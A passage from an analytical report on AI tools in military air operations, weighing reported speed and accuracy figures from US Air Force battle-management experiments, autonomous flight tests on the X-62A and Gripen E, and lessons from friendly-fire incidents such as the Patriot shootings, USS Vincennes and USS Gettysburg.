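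Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, gave the most striking figures. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he recalls that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. These figures give two different ratios:

elapsed time: 960 seconds ÷ 8 seconds = 120 times faster

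time per plan: (960 ÷ 3) ÷ (8 ÷ 10) = 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400 times faster

Breaking Defense reported the 400-fold figure, which is correct but partly reflects the seven extra plans the software produced. A commander may not need those plans, so the 120-fold figure is more useful to someone waiting for a set of options.

Even that may not be typical. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project by then, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software took under ten seconds, which would put the staff's time at under 160 seconds. But General Claude put the staff's time at 16 minutes, and another participant remembered about 10 minutes for a task in the unaided run. None of these accounts explains the discrepancy, which may reflect different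 tools, tasks or ways of timing them.

### Were the plans any good?

According to the official account, the software's accuracy in DASH 2 was on par with people's. General Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true if people also produced many plans that wouldn't work, in which case matching their accuracy is a low standard. The official account doesn't include the people's error rate, but it does state that one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. The Air Force predicted that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, but that figure is not a test result.

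Software that matches people's error rate can still produce far more errors. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are invalid. A battle manager would normally look only at the top of the ranked list, so the error rate among the first few suggestions matters most. The Department of War does not give that rate.

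The errors were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of a plan that pairs a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The weapon might suit the target on a clear day, so a tired planner could easily approve the plan. Having ten plans may not help, because software that ignores cloud may choose an infrared weapon in all of them, much as two classifiers that share a faulty emitter file make the same mistake.

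Someone therefore has to check the plans, and the eight seconds do not include that time. Suppose checking a plan takes one minute (an invented figure) and the staff's 16 minutes included checking their own plans. If the battle manager checks the AI's top three plans, the total is 3 minutes 8 seconds, about five times faster than the staff. Checking all ten would bring the total to 10 minutes 8 seconds, only 1.6 times faster. In either case, generating the plans instantly would save only eight seconds.

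The tools could be useful even if they were no faster than people, by suggesting options that battle managers might not consider. The scenario included warships, Army missile batteries and satellites, which many of the Air Force's battle managers knew little about. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that to investigate something he would automatically think of sending an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. A tool could suggest a satellite instead, which might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

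### DASH 3: the best tool against the average planner

The third experiment, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. For example, a bomber might have several routes to its target, each with its own risks and its own needs for refuelling, intelligence and protection from air defences. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, along with six company teams and one military team.

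Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard. Henley does not say how many plans people produced in those 19 minutes, so we can't calculate a time per plan, as we can for DASH 2.

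Ohlund described the machines' recommendations as "up to 90% faster", which does not match the times. Cutting 19 minutes to one minute saves about 95%, and a time below one minute would save more. The mismatch is stranger because "up to" should describe the best case. Ohlund may have been rounding cautiously or using a different set of runs, but Henley does not explain the difference.

The difference in quality, 97% against 48%, is more surprising than the difference in speed. Ohlund gave reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as investigating a strange electronic signal or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience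 of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

Before the experiment, people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers and their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. But before the timed test, the company behind the 97% result had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software. A planning staff could do the same before a campaign, but might not have time when new information arrives during a fight.

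The organisers also deliberately put the participants under stress, which is fair because real battle managers work under stress and it does not affect software. The unfamiliar problems are a more serious weakness in the comparison because they probably lowered the human score. Experienced staff working on ordinary air operations might have done much better than 48%.

The best tool's score may also be partly luck, so comparing it with typical human performance can be misleading. Suppose seven tools are equally good and each produces a valid plan 90% of the time. If each is scored on 30 plans, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will get 29 or more right (97%), which would make it look better than it is. Chance of this kind can't explain a gap as wide as 48% to 97%, but the average score of all the tools, which neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives, would be a better guide to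 what AI planning software can do.

The 97% result is also weak evidence about how the best tool would handle the kind of error with cloud that General Claude had described in DASH 2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers instead announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Ohlund reported that his team observed no "hallucinations", or invented information. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Any time spent finishing such a plan would add to the minute the software took to write it.

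Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that aircraft can carry out. If each step took people 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by only 7%, from 247 minutes to 229. The steps probably differ in length, but the Air Force would have to speed up many of them to make the whole process 19 times faster. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

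### MASH and the second 2026 experiment

In May 2026, the Air Force began linking the three functions from the 2025 experiments in its Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one tool that recommended possible actions against a target, another that ranked the weapons or other equipment for each action, and a third that added the support each combination would need. Different companies could supply the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the Air Force's battle managers.

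DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that analysis of the data was still under way. Ohlund said early trends showed a significant increase in speed, but gave no number. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, gave the most specific evidence. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one task a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool.

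This figure is one officer's recollection. His team had a week's practice by then, and the programmers had been improving the tools throughout. But unlike the eight seconds in DASH 2, his figure covers the team's whole job, including the work done by people.

| Experiment | What the figure compares | Reported gain |
|---|---|---:|
| DASH 1 | Average decision time, people without and with tools | 7 times |
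| DASH 2 | Time to produce a set of plans, staff and software | 120 times |
| DASH 3 | Time to produce plans, people and software | More than 19 times |
| MASH | Tasks completed in about an hour, one team without and with tools | 5 to 6 times |

The gains are much smaller in the two rows where people use the software and the measured time includes theirs. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and tools differed, but it is consistent with the time budget for a pilot, in which the human steps soon become the slowest part.

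A further DASH experiment, reported by the U.S. Space Force (2026) on 8 September, was separate from MASH, although both lasted two weeks, took place in Las Vegas and involved the Space Force. DefenseScoop's photograph of MASH is dated 13 May 2026, while the photographs of the DASH experiment in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* are dated 23 July.

In the July experiment, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Software compared the unaided runs with those using the companies' tools and showed participants the results immediately. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with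 no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real combat, but they make a score such as "97% viable" harder to interpret, because experts may disagree about which plans are sound.

### A wartime tool that delivers warnings faster

The Air Force has also used AI to get information to crews in combat. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate subcommittee on 12 May 2026 about a tool used since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Conley said US intelligence agencies had Top Secret information about threats, but many crews could receive only Secret material. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to get the information to a cockpit or a drone's ground control station. He said nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert it to the Secret level and make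 it available in cockpits in two to three seconds.

That is 400 to 900 times faster, but it measures only the delivery of information. The crew still has to read the warning, understand it and choose what to do. If this takes 15 seconds, the total time from intelligence report to decision falls from at least 20 minutes 15 seconds to about 18 seconds, even though the crew thinks no faster.

The time saved could still matter more to a crew than a faster decision. An aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 100 km in 20 minutes and 250 m in three seconds. A warning about a missile site 50 km ahead would therefore come too late if it took 20 minutes to arrive, but in good time if it took three seconds. The benefit depends on the crew having no other way to detect the site. If the aircraft's radar warning receiver has already picked up the missile radar, the intelligence report may add little.

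Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft over the previous 60 days, but Seck's account does not include them. Analysts could count the aircraft saved only by estimating how many would have been lost without the tool, and crews may also have changed their routes and tactics during those weeks for other reasons. The tool did not prevent every loss. Seck notes that enemy fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10, and Conley (2026) acknowledges in *Statement for the Record* that MQ-9 Reaper drones were lost in combat.

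Conley said the humans were on the loop rather than taking part in every step. This probably explains much of the time saved, since a person could hardly review a report in two or three seconds. It also means an error could reach a cockpit just as quickly. Seck's article gives no figure for how often the bots passed on something wrong or left out a detail a crew needed.

In his written statement, Conley makes a bigger claim about a different system, which processes video for intelligence analysts. He says it has cut the time "from detection to engagement from hours to seconds". That span would include the decision to attack, so the figure would be remarkable if it covered every step. But at the hearing, Conley said AI tools for analysing video spread information among intelligence staff in seconds instead of hours. If he meant the same system, the "seconds" may again refer mainly to delivery.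 He gives no measured times for the decision itself in either account.

### What would a fair cockpit comparison measure?

A fair test would measure the time from when information reaches the aircraft to when the crew commits to a choice. It would time noticing, understanding and choosing separately, and include any time the crew spends checking the software's advice. Otherwise, a tool could appear fast even if the pilot still had to do the slow parts of the work.

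Each crew would need to fly both with and without the adviser, with the sensors and displays otherwise unchanged. Half would start with the adviser and half without it, so that practice did not favour either condition. The programmers would also have to stop changing the software before the test began. In DASH and MASH they worked beside the battle managers and improved the tools during the tests, which is a good way to develop software but makes the results harder to compare.

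Judges would also have to score the decisions for accuracy, knowing the true identity and position of every aircraft but not which crews had help. Suppose that crews working alone decide in 16 seconds and are right 90 times in 100, while crews with an adviser decide in 9 seconds and are right 85 times. Reporting only the seven seconds saved would hide five extra wrong decisions in every 100. Whether the added speed justifies those errors depends on what they are, since turning away from a harmless aircraft is a far less serious mistake than shooting at it.

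Dangerous errors may be too rare to show up in a small trial. If an adviser leads crews to attack a friendly aircraft in 1% of decisions, a trial of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of including no such attack. Testers would need about 300 independent decisions without this error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Averages can also hide slow responses. If a crew decides in 2 seconds 19 times with an adviser's help, but the adviser confuses them for 30 seconds the twentieth time, their average is 3.4 seconds, even though the one long delay could be fatal.

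DASH and MASH do not provide this comparison because nobody in them was flying, and neither do simulated dogfights, in which software controls the aircraft. The published accounts of CAMA, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, VIPR, Rattlesnaq, Starsage and Project Overwatch include no measured decision times for pilots with and without the software. Air forces and manufacturers may have timed crews with these or other systems and kept the results classified.

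## What happens when the machine acts on the threat instead of advising?

When software only advises, the pilot must still understand the danger, choose a response and carry it out. Software that takes the controls can respond without the pilot, even in the last second or two, when a pilot could not react in time. US fighters have carried such software since 2014, but it keeps them from hitting the ground, which is a much simpler danger than an enemy aircraft or missile.

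### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter up when it is about to fly into the ground, so it can save a pilot who has passed out and cannot respond to a cockpit warning. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to crashes of this kind. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro writes that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data in 2003. Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

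Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how the system works. The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. On the F-16, the recovery is always to roll the wings level, then pull up at 5 g. The software compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. It flies the recovery only when the path no longer clears the buffer, and gives back control as soon as the aircraft is safe. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

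### Why it waits so long

Suppose a fighter is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m a second, with its wings already level. It loses about 177 m of height a second. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path after subtracting gravity. Levelling out at that rate uses about 470 m of height, so a recovery that starts at 470 m would bottom out at ground level. This calculation ignores the buffer and the time taken to build up to 5 g.

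Engineers call the time left before that point the "time available". For a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the example, the software would step in below about 735 m. A pilot who likes a 3-second margin would have pulled up at about 1,000 m and never noticed the system.

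There is no time to get the pilot's permission. If the pilot took the 5 seconds that the US regulator allows airline crews to respond to a collision-avoidance instruction, the fighter would drop another 885 m and hit the ground.

Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, so an early automatic recovery would ruin a manoeuvre that was under control. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers of the collision avoidance system therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical in getting pilots to accept the system.

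The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or turn the system off. A setting for low flying shrinks the buffers and gives less protection. The software doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a system it depends on has failed. The pilot is formally on the loop, although the system is most useful when the pilot is unconscious and can't intervene.

### Counting the people saved

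In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while a "pull up" warning sounded in the cockpit and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate, the aircraft would have fallen the full 17,000 feet in less than 19 seconds. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts a pilot's total incapacity after such a blackout at 28 seconds.

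Some pilots regain consciousness during the automatic pull-up and help finish it, as two who blacked out over Nevada did, according to Popular Science. They may still have needed the system. If it acted with 1.5 seconds left, a pilot who woke two seconds later would have been too late to recover alone.

Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots the system has saved. AFRL credits it with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives 15 people, which matches AFRL's 12 if three F-22 pilots are added. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 pilots, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, an alarm sounded and the disoriented pilot pulled up without help, so the software had only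 given advice. The F-22's version also relies on a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map, which makes it harder to establish afterwards what would have happened if it had not intervened.

Even the lowest total is good evidence that the system saves lives, because analysts can tell from a jet's recorded path whether it was about to crash. Shapiro adds that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. But the ground doesn't move, its height is mapped, and nobody has to decide whether it is hostile. The system also uses rules that engineers can inspect, not a trained model.

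### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning program, by Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the contest. If the two had been evenly matched, the software would have had about a 3% chance of winning all five fights.

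This was a real comparison with a human, but the software had a large advantage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that came second, which also beat a human pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's position, speed and attitude with no sensor error, and the program could adjust its controls 50 times a second. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that such perfect information let the winner take advantage of its very precise control. The safety limit was an artificial floor at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost the fight. Nobody was in the air, so the worst a risky manoeuvre could do was lose the match.

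The wider programme, Air Combat Evolution, then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified so that software can fly it. AFRL reported that AI agents piloted it on 12 flights in December 2022, and The Aviationist specifies that their opponents were simulated. In 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in all. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but none had to during the dogfights. Kohler does not report who won or how a human pilot performed in the same position.

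The AI did not have to find its opponent either. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout. The flights were therefore good evidence that a trained model could fly a real fighter close to another one, but weak evidence about how it would cope with an enemy that doesn't broadcast its position.

### Limits enforced by software

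The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds. That would leave a safety pilot very little time to notice a mistake and take over, though software can enforce some limits faster than a pilot can.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one method on the X-62A in September 2024. Auto GCAS switches from the pilot's commands to its own, whereas their software blends the two:

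command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The software predicts where that turn would take the aircraft, and h is the smallest safety margin along the way. The constant β sets how late the software intervenes. Suppose the margin is measured in seconds and β is 1. The backup then has 5% of the control with 3 seconds to spare, 37% with 1 second, and full control with none.

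A human pilot flew these tests and tried to break the limits. The software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. For g-force it only capped the command at 4 g, and the aircraft overshot by a fraction of a g because its controls took a moment to respond. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points and argue that the method could supervise an AI in the same way. In April 2026 the Air Force tried updated safety rules on the X-62A together with an outside developer's AI, in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results from the project.

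Limits like these can keep an AI away from the ground and inside the test range, but they don't stop it from chasing the wrong aircraft.

### Have Remy: evading a simulated missile

In late 2025, the Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tried to extend automatic protection against ground collisions to cover missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens the project's aim to that of Auto GCAS. When the X-62A received a warning of a surface-to-air missile, the AI flew an evasive manoeuvre without pilot input.

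Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points, with students from the school on board. The AI had trained on billions of simulated missions, and engineers also tested software that monitored whether it behaved the same way in flight. The Aviationist notes that the X-62A carries test pilots who can disengage the AI.

The Air Force test used a simulated warning and no real missile, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* states that the AI "detected the missile". The test therefore didn't cover detection, the step at which a real system might miss a launch or raise a false alarm. It supports the narrower claim that the AI could carry a manoeuvre learned in simulation over to a real jet.

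If the aircraft acted on every warning and only 28% of warnings were correct, as with the single classifier in the earlier example, 72 of every 100 manoeuvres would be needless. Auto GCAS avoids most false alarms by waiting until the last moment to act, which it can calculate from the terrain map. For a missile, the software would have to estimate that moment from uncertain data about the missile's position and performance.

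Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many of the simulated missiles the AI evaded, or how many a pilot would have evaded after the same warnings. OJ Sanchez, who ran the company's Skunk Works division at the time, said the aircraft responded "in a tactically appropriate way". No published reaction time supports the obvious inference that the AI was faster than a pilot.

### HAVE HEAT: flying on live sensor data

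In April 2026, the X-62A's AI handled more of the steps between detecting an aircraft and intercepting it. In a project called HAVE HEAT, it used live data from an infrared search and track pod on the X-62A to intercept a T-38, a crewed jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

A simulation can supply a target's exact position, whereas a real infrared sensor's data have errors and gaps. The AI's flying also affects what the sensor picks up next. If it turns so far that the target leaves the sensor's view, the track gets worse, and the AI has to base its next turn on that track. Engineers can find out whether this loop is stable only by testing the sensor and the AI together. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors and uncooperative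 opponents among the things missing from the X-62A's tests.

An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI also locked on to the targets itself in HAVE HEAT, a job humans had done in the earlier dogfights (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

The AI still did not have to identify the target, which everyone knew was a T-38, or rank threats, since there was only one target. The published accounts do not mention whether the T-38 tried to get away.

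DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that Rachel Kinard, the school's director of research, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, who commands a test squadron, flew on 16 April. The X-62A is normally set up so that its pilots can disengage the AI, but none of the accounts reports whether anyone needed to. They also don't compare the AI with a pilot using the same pod.

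The count of 27 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Even if the AI succeeded in all 27 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 10%.

The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with a radar, which could supply the range measurements that the infrared pod doesn't provide. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that installation should finish by the end of 2026 and that more elaborate tests should start in early 2027. According to The War Zone, six other F-16s modified for work on autonomy under a project called VENOM had begun flight tests by July 2026.

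### Centaur on the Gripen E

Sweden had tested an AI with live sensor data almost a year before HAVE HEAT. In May and June 2025, Centaur, a trained model from the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. On the third of three flights described by Saab (2025), Centaur faced a real Gripen D beyond visual range and used sensor data to track it. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, and in some runs cut off data from command and control to check that Centaur could work without it.

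Centaur had full control of the aircraft's movements, but Helsing (2025) notes that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur cued the pilot to fire weapons but did not fire them itself, so the human supervised the flying ("on the loop") and decided whether to shoot ("in the loop"). A pilot who has not been flying the aircraft may find it hard to judge such a cue in a few seconds, which is part of the wider dispute over who should decide.

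Helsing claims that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions. The trials set it against a crewed aircraft, but neither company has given a score. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*, a Helsing vice president estimates that the version on the third flight had gained the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. That estimate describes training time and doesn't show how well Centaur flies. Wandt said it is no longer "a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported fighter. He is well placed to judge, but Saab is selling the aircraft and holds a 5% stake in Helsing.

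The team could have measured a human baseline with little extra equipment. It was already varying the starting conditions between runs, so a pilot could have flown the Gripen E from the same starting points, against the same opponent and with the same sensor data.

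## How do these systems fail, and when do crews trust them wrongly?

Whether software acts on a threat or only advises the crew, it depends on a track and a label, and either the track or the label can be wrong. Suppose a friendly aircraft appears at the top of a pilot's threat list, marked with a red diamond. The mistake could have started at any of five points, and the remedy depends on which one.

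### Where an error can start

The sensor data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an opponent is deceiving it. Opponents can jam a radar with noise, release decoys, or send back copies of the radar's own pulses. Each microsecond of delay adds about 150 m to the measured range, so a copy that arrives 10 microseconds late looks like an aircraft 1.5 km behind the real one. An infrared sensor would detect only one heat source in that direction. This suggests that the second aircraft is false but doesn't prove it, since two real aircraft flying one behind the other could look the same.

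The data may also be correct but attached to the wrong track, as when the software assigns a friendly aircraft's transponder reply to a nearby enemy. Even if the track is right, the label may be wrong because of an outdated emitter file or a poor estimate of how many contacts are hostile. The threat ranking may be wrong even when the label is right, and the pilot may misread a display that is entirely correct.

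All five can lead to a shot at the wrong aircraft. Retraining a classifier could correct a wrong label, but it wouldn't stop a pilot from misreading a correct one. Official inquiries have examined both problems, though in a missile battery and a warship rather than a cockpit.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends areas on the ground against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the panel judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also fired on two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

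The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery that fired on it had wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its rules for self-defence. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a loss of power, and that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally. The investigators also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the operators' training.

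The operators had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). FlightGlobal describes the battery as being in "autonomous mode", which here meant that people were still operating it, but without its communications suite. The software's label was wrong, the IFF gave no reply, and the operators had little else to check the label against.

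In the second shooting, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board found weaknesses beyond the two shootings. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems performed "very poorly", as they had in many exercises. Air defence units did not reliably share or match their tracks. Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

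That design made sense for a heavy missile attack, when operators would have little time to question each label. But in this campaign coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine missiles were engaged. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The panel recommended more operator control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. More control alone would do little to help operators who had no independent evidence and had learned to accept the software's labels.

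### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed and transmitted a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator also wrongly associated a military code with the airliner. The code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment aimed at the airport while the airliner flew on.

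The investigators thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. Once the crew expected an F-14, they fitted new information to that belief. The display also made it hard to tell a climb from a descent, because altitude appeared as a number on a small screen and an operator had to compare successive readings.

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, much longer than the Patriot operators had. The correct altitude was already available, so faster processing would not have helped him. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped.

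### How far the two cases apply to a cockpit

A ship or missile battery can't turn away from an incoming missile, so waiting for more information is dangerous. A fighter pilot can often gain time by turning away, or sometimes fly close enough to see the other aircraft. But the pilot of a single-seat fighter has no one on board to correct a mistake, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had a roomful of people who could have done so. The breakdown in communication on the Vincennes therefore applies less directly to a cockpit than Patriot's problem, which was that enemies were rare among thousands of friendly aircraft.

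Visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Black Hawk helicopters as Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The Defense Science Board also records a 2003 case in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### A missing reply from a broken system

A more recent inquiry shows how a fault can mislead people who don't know about it. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, then fired at a second F/A-18. The crew of the first jet ejected safely, and the missile fired at the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

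The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what Navy investigators found. During a drone and missile attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels, the ship's crew identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's data link had been dropping out, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working.

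Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of contacts are hostile and that a working IFF set gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a hostile contact as from a friendly one, so it raises the probability that a contact is hostile from 2% to about 29%. If the set is broken, every contact is silent and the probability stays at 2%. A crew unaware of the fault would treat the silence as strong evidence when it was no evidence at all. Fusion software would make the same mistake unless it received the IFF set's status along with its replies.

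Some of the people involved had better information. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's staff first saw a sign of trouble when its legal officer noticed "blue", or friendly, tracks on what the ship had reported as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the commanding officer. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the Gettysburg's problem connecting IFF with the combat system existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting such deficiencies.

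### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran campaign

Official findings on the 2026 shootings are much less detailed. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US command for the Middle East, reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived.

The statement doesn't specify what shot down the F-15Es. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, the error happened in a cockpit, which makes it more relevant to AI copilots than the Patriot or Vincennes cases. A former US fighter pilot said that a pilot on air defence normally queries the other aircraft's transponder and, without a friendly reply, identifies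 it by eye. It is not clear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, or where the procedure failed.

On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was rescued in good condition. CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed official said American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16 (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*), but CENTCOM has not named the type.

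Toropin also reports that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The phrase could cover a wrong label, a pilot who selected the wrong symbol, or a missile that followed the wrong aircraft. CENTCOM has not explained which of these happened, and a full investigation is under way. Neither this account nor the March statement mentions AI, so these losses are not evidence for or against AI copilots, but they do show that misidentification is still a danger for modern air forces.

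### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

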